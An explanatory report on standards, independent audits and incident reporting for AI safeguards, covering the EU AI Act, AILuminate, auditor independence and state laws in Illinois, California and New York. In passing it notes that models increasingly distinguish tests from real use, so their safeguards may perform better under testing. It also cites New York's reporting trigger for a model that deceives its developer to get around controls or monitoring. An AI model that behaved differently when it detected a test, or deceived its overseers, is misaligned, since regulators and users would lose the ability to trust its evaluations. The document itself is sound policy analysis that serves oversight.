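The AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. The Act states these duties broadly, so the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to work out the technical detail. Once the Commission lists one of the resulting standards in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it get a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume they meet the corresponding legal requirements unless there is evidence that they don't.

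The Commission announced the first listing of a harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The law firm Arthur Cox's bulletin *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that EN 18286 covers the quality management system required by Article 17 of the Act. Following the standard creates no presumption of conformity with Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which is much closer to what a safeguard test would measure.

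Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems so that the standards could be ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules. A timeline from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, also shows the Act taking full effect in 2028. Even then, a general chatbot usually won't count as high-risk unless someone builds it into something like a system for grading exams.

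On 27 November 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request matters because technical committees write these standards, and the presumption of conformity gives them legal effect.

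Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light* describes a ban that applies from 2 December 2026 to AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A developer that never intended its system to make such images can still break the rule if they are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the developer lacks "reasonable technical safeguards" to prevent them and correct reported misuse.

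EN 18286 does not help decide what is reasonable. A court might have to judge whether a filter that lets through one request in 50 is good enough, and whether the developer's own test is enough to prove that figure.

### A test with grades

AILuminate is the closest equivalent to a helmet test for chatbots. It comes from MLCommons, the consortium that also produced the jailbreak benchmark. Maple and colleagues describe a test with more than 24,000 prompts per language, covering twelve hazards that include violent crime, hate, self-harm, breaches of privacy and specialised advice. MLCommons publishes some of the prompts as a practice set and keeps the others private for the official test. A group of AI models evaluates the answers, and the system receives an overall grade and one for each hazard.

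The first version of the MLCommons benchmark graded systems from Poor to Excellent. An Excellent system gave unsafe answers to fewer than 0.1% of prompts. MLCommons assigned the lower grades by comparing a system with a reference based on existing models, so it could start grading before anyone had agreed on a tolerable level of risk. But this means a system graded "Good" is only good relative to current products, and it may not be safe enough for a school.

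Suppose 12,000 of the prompts are private and divided evenly, giving 1,000 for each hazard. By the 3/n rule, a run without failures would show that the overall failure rate was below about 0.025%, but only that the rate for any one hazard was below about 0.3%. The test would therefore be large enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1% overall, but not for self-harm alone. The judge would also need a false-alarm rate well below 0.1%, or false alarms could outnumber the real failures.

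AILuminate tests one prompt and one answer at a time, so it can't detect a safeguard that weakens over a long conversation. A chatbot that refused everything would score very well, so Maple and colleagues recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores.

The grades serve as a pass mark only if a buyer or regulator requires a minimum grade. For example, a school authority could refuse to buy any chatbot graded below Very Good on self-harm.

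### Where AI practice departs from established risk management

A committee writing a standard for safeguards like EN 1078, the European standard for bicycle helmets, could not simply copy the methods of older industries. Ziosi and colleagues, a group of 29 researchers led from Oxford, listed 39 open problems for advanced AI across the stages of conventional risk management. They classify 19 as a poor fit with established frameworks, 12 as failures to carry out agreed practices, and 8 as a lack of scientific consensus. The list is meant to be illustrative, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

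Safety engineers usually estimate the risk before protection and the risk that remains afterwards, but AI developers increasingly estimate marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with a baseline such as human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's product. If each new model adds 5% to the risk of the one before, ten releases raise the risk by 63%, even though each looked acceptable compared with the last. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" effect. A standard could prevent it by setting one fixed baseline for all developers.

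Developers also tend to accept or reject risks one at a time. Conventional safety practice judges the total risk as well, because five risks that are each tolerable may be intolerable together. That judgement is hard to make for AI because there is no obvious way to add a risk of fraud to a risk of discrimination.

The most serious difference between AI safeguards and established safety standards is the lack of evidence about how well AI controls work. Engineers know from long experience how often pressure valves stick, but many AI controls are only a few years old, and some have no sustained record in real use. Ziosi and colleagues list this lack of evidence among the problems on which there is no scientific consensus.

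Monitoring reduces risk only if someone acts on an alert in time, and alerts may become less accurate as users and models change. A standard for monitoring would therefore have to test the response as well as the detector, for instance by planting test conversations and measuring how long the company takes to suspend the accounts used.

Some measurement problems are easier to fix. Ziosi and colleagues report that small differences in prompts or set-up can change evaluation results considerably, and that red-teaming depends on the testers' skill. A shared test method that specified the prompts, the settings and the testers' experience could remove much of this variation.

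### Is it too early?

The gaps in the evidence support an argument against standardising safeguard tests now. Methods change so quickly that a standard would soon be out of date. If the chosen test were weak, industry and regulators would be stuck with it, and developers would train their systems to pass it.

*The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026), a literature review for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, reports that new risks emerged almost daily during the work, a pace far out of step with existing standards. It concludes that AI needs better assurance, not that standards should wait. One standard that lags behind is ISO/IEC 42001. Ziosi and colleagues point out that it was developed largely before general-purpose AI emerged, and mainly for systems built for a narrow task.

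A standard can set a minimum level of performance for safeguards, even though rapid change is a good reason not to prescribe their design. UL rates a safe by the minutes it resists attack, so it doesn't need to revise the rating whenever someone invents a better steel. A safeguard standard could likewise require that fewer than 1 in 1,000 plain harmful requests succeed, whether the developer uses refusal training, a classifier or something new. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard sets a similar minimum for known attacks. Grades above the minimum would help, since companies may be tempted to stop there.

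Weak tests sometimes last a long time. For about two decades, European regulators measured car emissions with a laboratory driving cycle that was much gentler than real driving. Carmakers learned to do well on this test, and the gap between official and real fuel consumption grew.

Standards bodies usually keep tests up to date by revising them on a schedule. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, which is too slow for AI. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, updates its tests every few years and announces the changes in advance, so interpreting a car's star rating requires knowing the year of the test. For safeguards, a standing committee could replace some test items every quarter and reconsider the pass mark every year. If the committee missed a revision, certificates based on the old test could lapse automatically, which would give everyone a reason to keep the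 test up to date.

Training to the test is the hardest problem. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that turned on the full pollution controls only when it detected a laboratory test. Researchers had discovered the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. An AI developer's safeguards could also perform better in tests than in real use, even without cheating, because published test items may be in a model's training data and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

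Keeping test prompts secret makes it harder for a chatbot to pass by memorising answers. If a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 1% of AILuminate's practice prompts and 8% of the official ones, it has probably memorised the practice prompts. MLCommons also keeps the prompts in its jailbreak benchmark secret, partly to prevent developers from tuning their systems to them, but it allows authorised auditors and trusted researchers to review the evidence. Outsiders could not otherwise judge the quality of a secret test.

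However, test items don't stay secret for long. Testing a hosted chatbot requires sending the prompts to the developer's servers, which may log them. The standard would need to forbid the developer from training on those logs, or supply new items for each test. Keeping items secret also doesn't prevent a model from recognising the style of a test, so some items should resemble ordinary conversations, with permission from the people who wrote them.

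The argument for waiting to set standards is strongest for skilled attackers, because the hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak are still too noisy a measure for a pass mark. It is weak for plain requests, where people can agree on most labels and count the failures. Waiting also has a drawback in Europe, where courts may have to interpret "reasonable technical safeguards" without a test.

### A draft for one safeguard

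The EU ban on intimate images is a good case for working out what a safeguard standard should contain. The standard in this example would cover filters that stop an image generator from undressing real people.

A standard for testing safeguards would begin by describing the threat, including who might misuse the system and with what skill, tools and time. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. For AI content safeguards, the main threat is someone with no special skill who has an ordinary photograph, an hour and a few prompts copied from a forum. A second class of attacker could be an experienced jailbreaker with 40 hours.

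The standard should cover the whole product, including every way users can reach the generator. A test of Grok on X alone, for example, would have missed the separate Grok app. A company that builds an app on another developer's model should have to test the two together, because the company's settings may weaken the model's original safeguards.

A safeguard test needs a definition of failure that two people can apply. For example, a failure could be a realistic image that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts without their consent. Two trained reviewers would judge each image, a third would settle disagreements, and the test report would state how often the first two disagreed. Adult volunteers could supply photographs of themselves and agree to their use in the test. Testers can't use this approach for child sexual abuse material, which is illegal to produce in most countries. They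 would need a lawful substitute, such as checking whether the filter blocks a request before the generator runs.

The committee would publish a practice set of requests and keep an official set secret. Both should include harmless requests, such as swimwear adverts and medical drawings, so that a filter can't pass by blocking everything.

The pass marks might look like this, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

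| Test | Size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 3,000 | No failures |
| Harmless requests | 1,000 | At most 20 blocked |
| Unskilled people, one hour each | 300 people | Nobody succeeds |
| Experienced jailbreakers, 40 hours each | 30 people | None yet; publish how many succeed and how long they take |

If none of the test requests in the top row succeeded, the result would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such requests succeed. A regulator, not the developer, should set the pass marks after hearing from victims, developers and ordinary users.

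An independent laboratory would run the official test and publish the product version, the settings and the results, including any earlier failed attempts. A filter that fails exactly 1 in 1,000 requests has about a 5% chance of passing the test in the top row on a single attempt. If the developer could take the test 20 times with new requests and report only the best result, the chance of at least one pass would be about 64%.

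The standard would end with rules for retesting. A new model would require the full set of tests, while a change to the filter or its threshold would require at least the tests with plain and harmless requests. If someone published a working jailbreak, the developer would have a week to show that it no longer worked. Every certificate would expire after a year.

These triggers need to be explicit. According to Mondaq, high-risk systems already in service when the postponed duties begin will come under the AI Act only if their design changes significantly, so a developer could try to stay outside the Act by describing a new model as a routine update. Under the draft standard, replacing the model would count as a significant change whatever the developer called it.

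## Independent audits of AI safeguards

The draft standard depends on an independent laboratory to run the official test. If the developer hires that laboratory, tells it what to examine and can replace it the following year, the laboratory has a reason to be lenient. A better test doesn't remove that reason, so outside auditors' working terms matter as much as their methods.

### What counts as an audit

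People in the AI industry use "audit" loosely for almost any check by an outsider. In the stricter sense, an audit is an examination of an organisation against stated criteria by a party independent of it.

Suppose a developer claims that its classifier misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 plain requests for help with a biological weapon. An evaluator measures the classifier's performance, for example by sending it 3,000 such requests and reporting that two got through. A red team tries to break the classifier, so its successes show that a weakness exists but not how often ordinary requests get through. An auditor checks the developer's claim, including whether the developer tested the version it sells, whether anyone left out unfavourable results, and whether two failures are few enough to support the claim. Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard, which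 an authorised body usually issues after an audit.

Letting an outside group test a model for a week is an evaluation, but it is an audit only if the group can also check the developer's claims against a written criterion.

Five questions help to judge how independent an outside check is:

1. Who pays, and does the fee depend on the result?
2. Who chooses the auditor?
3. Who sets the scope?
4. What access does the auditor get, including time?
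5. Who decides what to publish?

Companies pay their own financial auditors, so payment alone doesn't disqualify an auditor of AI safeguards. The risk to independence grows when the company also picks the auditor, narrows the scope and can keep the report private.

### Four business days

Outside evaluators already test many leading models before release, but developers mostly set the terms. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that measures how much models know about dangerous biology, five business days with Astra before the release. SecureBio got four and had to reduce the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

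The public knows about the four days because SecureBio disclosed them when it answered AEF-1's questions, which also cover conflicts of interest. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

Evaluators who refuse payment from a developer can still have something to lose from a harsh report. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, doesn't take fees from AI companies, but it uses their products without paying for all the computing power and gets access to unreleased models. METR acknowledges that these benefits encourage "a cordial relationship". It also shares a building with some AI company staff, and some of the people who worked on the evaluation in question have close personal relationships with such staff. To its credit, METR disclosed these ties itself.

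In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced a different arrangement, in which evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he is interested in doing the same. Embedded evaluators could solve the four-day problem, because they would be present while the developer builds and tests its safeguards.

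But Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote the company's AI tools to other businesses. A damaging finding could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Neither company addressed the conflict in its press release, NPR reports. A firm with no stake in selling Claude would have been a better choice for the first such partnership.

Finding evaluators with no ties to the companies they assess may be unrealistic. Only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work, and Robin Bloomfield, a founder of Adelard, points out that anyone with the right expertise has probably had some contact with the companies. Rules about which ties disqualify an evaluator are more practical than requiring evaluators to have none.

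### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes the accord as a voluntary, single-page agreement.

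*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes the accord's auditor clause, which calls for independent assessments of "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The developer decides how its safeguards are intended to operate, so a weak filter can pass, as it can under ISO/IEC 42001. The clause also allows an evaluator instead of an auditor, so a company could meet it with a few days of testing.

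In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, Desai (2026) criticises the accord for not defining who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments and would probably gain business from stricter rules on who qualifies, but her reading of the text is correct. Business Standard's *US AI accord* likewise notes that the accord appoints no common auditor and specifies no testing method.

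The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which carries a White House statement of 3 December. The auditors may therefore be in place a month before the standards they would presumably check. Hiring them early gives them time to prepare, but it would also let a company draft its standards with its auditor's help and then have the same firm judge the result. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls the accord nonbinding, so missing these dates would not break the law.

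### What Illinois and California require

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires annual independent audits, while the comparable laws in California and New York don't. The audit requirement in the law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies to "large frontier developers", defined as companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later.

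California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), requires a state agency to publish criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. Developers do not have to use these organizations. The second, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that a company needs to comply with state law.

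| | White House Accord | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Not stated | Developer pays; fee can't depend on result | Company may pay; fee can't depend on result | Company may pay a reasonable fee |
| Choice of auditor | Developer | Developer, if neither has a financial interest in the other | Company, if it wants an audit | Company, from the register |
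| Scope | Whether controls work "as intended" | Compliance with the Act's main section | Not fixed | Controls needed to comply with state law |
| Access | Not stated | All materials reasonably necessary | Not stated | No guarantee, but auditor must report gaps |
| Publication | Not stated; board committee gets reports | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Auditor sends the state a yearly summary of its methods | Report goes to the company |

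Illinois has the most complete audit requirements. The audit report must describe any material departures from the law, assess the company's internal controls in detail, explain the audit method and list conflicts of interest. A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

Under the Illinois Act, developers must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and an auditor reports whether they did. This check is weak because developers write the framework themselves, and the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues criticised would leave an auditor little to check. A safety case would give the auditor a specific argument to test, but the Act doesn't require one.

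The Act also defines "catastrophic" risks narrowly, as those of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition covers a filter against weapons requests, but not a filter against sexual images of real people or a chatbot's handling of individual suicidal users.

The developer sends the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency a redacted copy of the report, and any version they obtain on request may also be redacted. Developers may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what they removed. Regulators could better judge those justifications if they had the full text.

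The California bills became less strict before enactment. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft of SB 813 would have set up a commission to publish minimum and advanced standards for AI safety. The final law has no such commission. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version only forbids the individuals doing the audit from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

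AB 1405 still contains two useful rules. Auditors may not evaluate systems or controls they helped design, and they may not take on an audit if a business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. If the second rule applied to Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, the companies would have to explain why their business relationship doesn't impair the auditor's objectivity. SB 813 gives developers a modest reason to volunteer for audits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider that the developer had an audit under the state's standards, although the audit doesn't settle the case.

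The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar new substantive obligations on developers concerning third-party audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). On 19 November its Democratic sponsor proposed letting stronger state laws stand. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* reports that Pritzker wants this too. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves the chances that the Illinois audits will survive, but Trump would have to sign any bill.

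### Who pays the inspector

Under the Illinois Act, the company chooses and pays the firm that audits it. Economists have tested what happens when a regulator chooses and pays the auditor instead.

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in which 473 factories were randomly divided into two groups. Factories in one group kept hiring their own auditors. In the other group, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team repeated some of these auditors' measurements without warning, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings matched the team's.

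Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors in the reformed group were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories they audited responded by polluting less.

The trial changed assignment, payment and checking together, so it can't show which mattered most. Emissions are also easier to measure than the quality of a safeguard. Two honest red teams may reach different results on the same safeguard, while two teams using the same probe in the same chimney should get similar readings. The findings therefore transfer best to tests with fixed items and clear failures, such as the share of plain harmful requests that a chatbot answers.

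Illinois could adopt most of Gujarat's reform for tests of that kind with few additions to its existing scheme. The Act already requires each large developer to pay its share of the scheme's running costs. The state could collect audit fees in the same way and assign each company an auditor at random from a list of qualified firms without conflicts of interest.

A second team could then repeat part of the work. Suppose an auditor reports on 100 tests and conceals failures in five of them. If the second team repeats 20 tests at random, it has a 68% chance of including at least one of the five. An auditor who expects to work in the field for years would probably not take that risk. Chatbots can give different answers to the same prompt, so the second team would have to run each test several times before accusing the auditor.

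### An audit law that few companies seemed to follow

Even good auditors achieve little if companies can decide that the law doesn't apply to them. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers employers who use certain automated tools to screen job candidates. These employers must have an independent auditor compare the tool's results by sex and by race or ethnicity, and must publish a summary.

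In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers, as a job seeker would, for audit reports and for the notices that the law requires employers to give candidates. The students found 18 reports and 13 notices. The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or weigh heavily in the decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it.

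The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that New York City officials had reviewed 32 companies for compliance with the city's law on auditing hiring tools and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Neither review shows whether audits made hiring fairer, and the law doesn't require employers to stop using a tool that scores badly.

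Illinois avoids the worst of this problem because revenue and computing power are much harder to dispute than how much a tool influences a decision. It also penalizes developers that fail to publish. But developers still have to decide when a model has been "substantially modified" and needs a new transparency report, which leaves some of the same room for interpretation.

### When the company's own staff certify

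Some developers may prefer internal reviewers, who know the system best. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, similarly lets approved manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. These employees have the access that outside evaluators of AI lack, but the manufacturer pays their salaries.

The Boeing 737 MAX went through this system. It had a new function called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. During development, Boeing expanded MCAS so that it could also act at low speed and move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Key FAA staff didn't get a full account of the change. MCAS acted on readings from a single sensor. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both aircraft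 crashed, killing 346 people in total.

A 2020 report by a House committee cites Boeing's 2016 survey of its employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who answered, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve these employees individually and prohibited managers from interfering with their work.

Regulators had delegated certification work for decades while flying became extremely safe, and Boeing made engineering mistakes that an outside reviewer might have missed, so delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes. But the case shows that reviewers' expertise and access can't make up for pressure from their employer, especially if the regulator doesn't hear about a late change.

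The AI arrangements have less protection than Boeing's did. The accord's internal teams answer to the company, as Boeing's delegates did, but no regulator can withhold approval. Embedded evaluators have a different employer, but NPR's account of the Accenture arrangement mentions no power to stop a release, so their influence may depend on what they can tell people outside Anthropic.

### Access without leaks

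Developers have serious reasons to limit what outsiders see. Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without safeguards. A report that describes a working jailbreak would help attackers, and conversation logs contain customers' secrets.

Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that an auditor who can only send prompts and read answers will miss too much. They also described technical, physical and legal ways to give deeper access without much added risk of a leak. Most of the developers' worries have a fairly specific remedy:

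- An auditor doesn't need a copy of the weights. The auditor can write a test program, watch it run on the developer's machines and take away only the results.
- A public report can give the number and severity of the jailbreaks found, and leave out their wording. The developer and the regulator would get the details.
- To look for harmful requests that the classifier missed, the auditor can read a random sample of unflagged conversations in a secure room, after software has removed names and addresses.

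The Illinois Act allows a developer to require the auditor to work on its premises, restrict note-taking and forbid the removal of documents. Such rules protect secrets, but strict ones can make an audit impossible to check, because nobody can repeat an analysis from memory. California's AB 1405, by contrast, requires auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for at least ten years. An audit firm could satisfy both laws with one audit by leaving a sealed copy of its working papers with a third party, if the developer agreed.

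Confidentiality is a good reason to keep model weights on the developer's servers and to avoid publishing jailbreaks that still work. It doesn't explain why SecureBio got four days with Astra instead of 20, because 16 more days with the same access would have revealed few additional secrets. The release date is a more likely reason. A developer could largely avoid the conflict between testing and release schedules by giving evaluators access several weeks earlier, while the model is still changing, and using the last few days to repeat the most important tests on the version it intends to sell.

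## Incident records and investigations

Even a good audit misses some weaknesses, some of which users find once a product is on sale. Developers can learn from these failures only if someone records them and works out why they happened.

Suppose a chatbot tends to suggest mixing bleach with an ammonia cleaner, which gives off toxic gas, and no filter checks its answers for dangerous mixtures. This is a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm. If a user gets the advice but stops after reading the warning on the bottle, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but didn't. If the user mixes the two and ends up in hospital, that is an incident. The safeguards failed in the same way both times, so investigators can learn as much about them from the near miss as from the incident.

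Sources differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, and notes that no definition was generally accepted as of July 2025. The OECD uses "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to an incident, including many near misses. Databases that use different definitions can therefore count the same events differently.

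### Two ways to learn from a bad flight

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

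Pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA can't fine them or suspend their licences. Its analysts read the reports, sometimes phone the reporter for details, remove anything that identifies the person, and alert whoever can fix an urgent problem. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA receives about 100,000 reports a year. Because reporting is voluntary, NASA warns against using the number of reports to estimate how often something happens.

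Accident investigators study far fewer events in much more depth. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board does this work, and it is independent of the aviation regulator, so it can criticise the regulator too. Its investigators choose their own questions and can compel people to hand over evidence. The airline and the manufacturer contribute expertise but don't write the findings. In its final report, the board states a probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't order anyone to make them.

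The 2018 Lion Air crash shows why incident records and investigations depend on each other. The evening before the crash, the same aircraft had the same fault on another flight, and the crew landed safely. Their maintenance log entry left out a stall warning that had lasted for most of the flight. The next crew took off without knowing about it, and the public learned of the omission only because Indonesian investigators reconstructed both flights.

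Several AI developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), it is unclear how they use the agreement in practice.

### What two million reports can't show

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public database of medical device failures called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. They must also report malfunctions that would probably cause either if they happened again, so the duty covers some near misses. The FDA receives more than two million reports a year.

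A doctor who finds 500 reports about one insulin pump and 50 about another can't tell from those counts which is safer. The first pump may have ten times as many users, and MAUDE, the FDA's database of device reports, doesn't record how many people use a device. The hospitals using the second pump may also be worse at reporting. In 1986, before MAUDE existed, congressional auditors found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Congress then tightened the rules, but the FDA still lists under-reporting among the database's limitations.

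Until 2019, the FDA let certain manufacturers summarise malfunctions in a separate system that the public couldn't search. They recorded more than a million events there in about three years.

MAUDE helps people notice that a device can fail in a particular way, especially when several hospitals send similar reports. Someone then has to examine the device and find out how many are in use.

### Databases built from the news

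The two best-known public records of AI failures depend mostly on news reports. Partnership on AI launched the AI Incident Database in 2020, and a separate non-profit now runs it. Anyone can submit a published account of harm, usually a news article, and editors group the accounts that describe the same event. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automates most of this work. Its software scans news stories, picks out those that seem to describe an AI incident or hazard, and groups them by event.

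Both databases can record failures without a developer's cooperation, which is an advantage when developers prefer to keep failures private. A red team can search them for things to test, and a school can check whether a chatbot like the one it wants to buy has already harmed a pupil.

An event has to interest a journalist before it enters either database. The sexual images that Grok posted in public drew worldwide coverage, while a $300 loss to a scam with an AI-written script will probably never make the news. Near misses seldom make the news either, although the AI Incident Database accepts them. A request that a filter blocks isn't news, so neither database can show how often safeguards work.

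The entries also tend to lack details that would help an engineer. A news story may not specify which version of the model gave the answer, whether the user had evaded a filter, or whether the model was open-weight with its safeguards removed. Without those facts, nobody can tell whether a safeguard was in place or which one failed.

Yearly totals are even harder to interpret. If people use chatbots three times as much as the year before and the failure rate halves, the number of failures rises by 50%, even though the safeguards have improved. A change in press interest can also raise or lower the total, even if the products stay the same.

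### Ten failures out of how many?

Suppose two developers each report ten conversations in which their chatbot gave dangerous advice. If the first chatbot had a million conversations and the second a billion, the first failed in one conversation in 100,000 and the second in one in 100 million. The first chatbot's failure rate is a thousand times higher, which can't be seen from the counts alone.

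Even those rates assume that the developers found every failure. The number reported is roughly

conversations × failure rate × share of failures reported

If the first developer finds half of its failures and the second finds one in 500, the true totals are 20 and 5,000. The true failure rates are one in 50,000 and one in 200,000, so the thousandfold difference between the reported rates shrinks to a fourfold one. A developer that improves its monitoring will also report more failures at first, so ranking developers by raw counts would make it look worse.

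A method biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake may help developers estimate how many bad answers they have missed. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and count how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose user complaints reveal 40 bad answers and a separate search by staff reveals 50, with 10 in both groups. The estimated total is 40 × 50 ÷ 10, or 200, of which the developer has found 80. This assumes that the two methods find failures independently; if both tend to find the most obvious ones, the true total is higher.

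The denominator of an incident rate should also include only the conversations in which the harm could occur. If 1,500 of a million conversations (0.15%) concern suicide, ten bad answers about suicide are a rate of one in 150. Dividing by all million conversations would give one in 100,000 and make the same safeguard look much more reliable.

### What the law makes developers report

By December 2026, the European Union and several American states had laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report serious failures.

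| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most advanced general-purpose models | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | As above, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | As above | No duty to publish |
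| California SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice | Reports confidential; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | "Critical safety incident" | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice | Reports confidential; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |

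The EU duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The Act's separate reporting duty for high-risk systems will matter in practice once the postponed high-risk rules apply, from December 2027. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

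New York's law follows on 1 January 2027. The state opened its registration portal for developers on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), which adds that the state's public-records law doesn't apply to the reports. Similar duties will apply in Illinois from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

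California and New York define a critical safety incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but both states set the same high threshold for that risk as Illinois does for its audits.

One trigger covers near misses. The New York version, quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. Unlike the EU definition, the New York version doesn't require actual harm.

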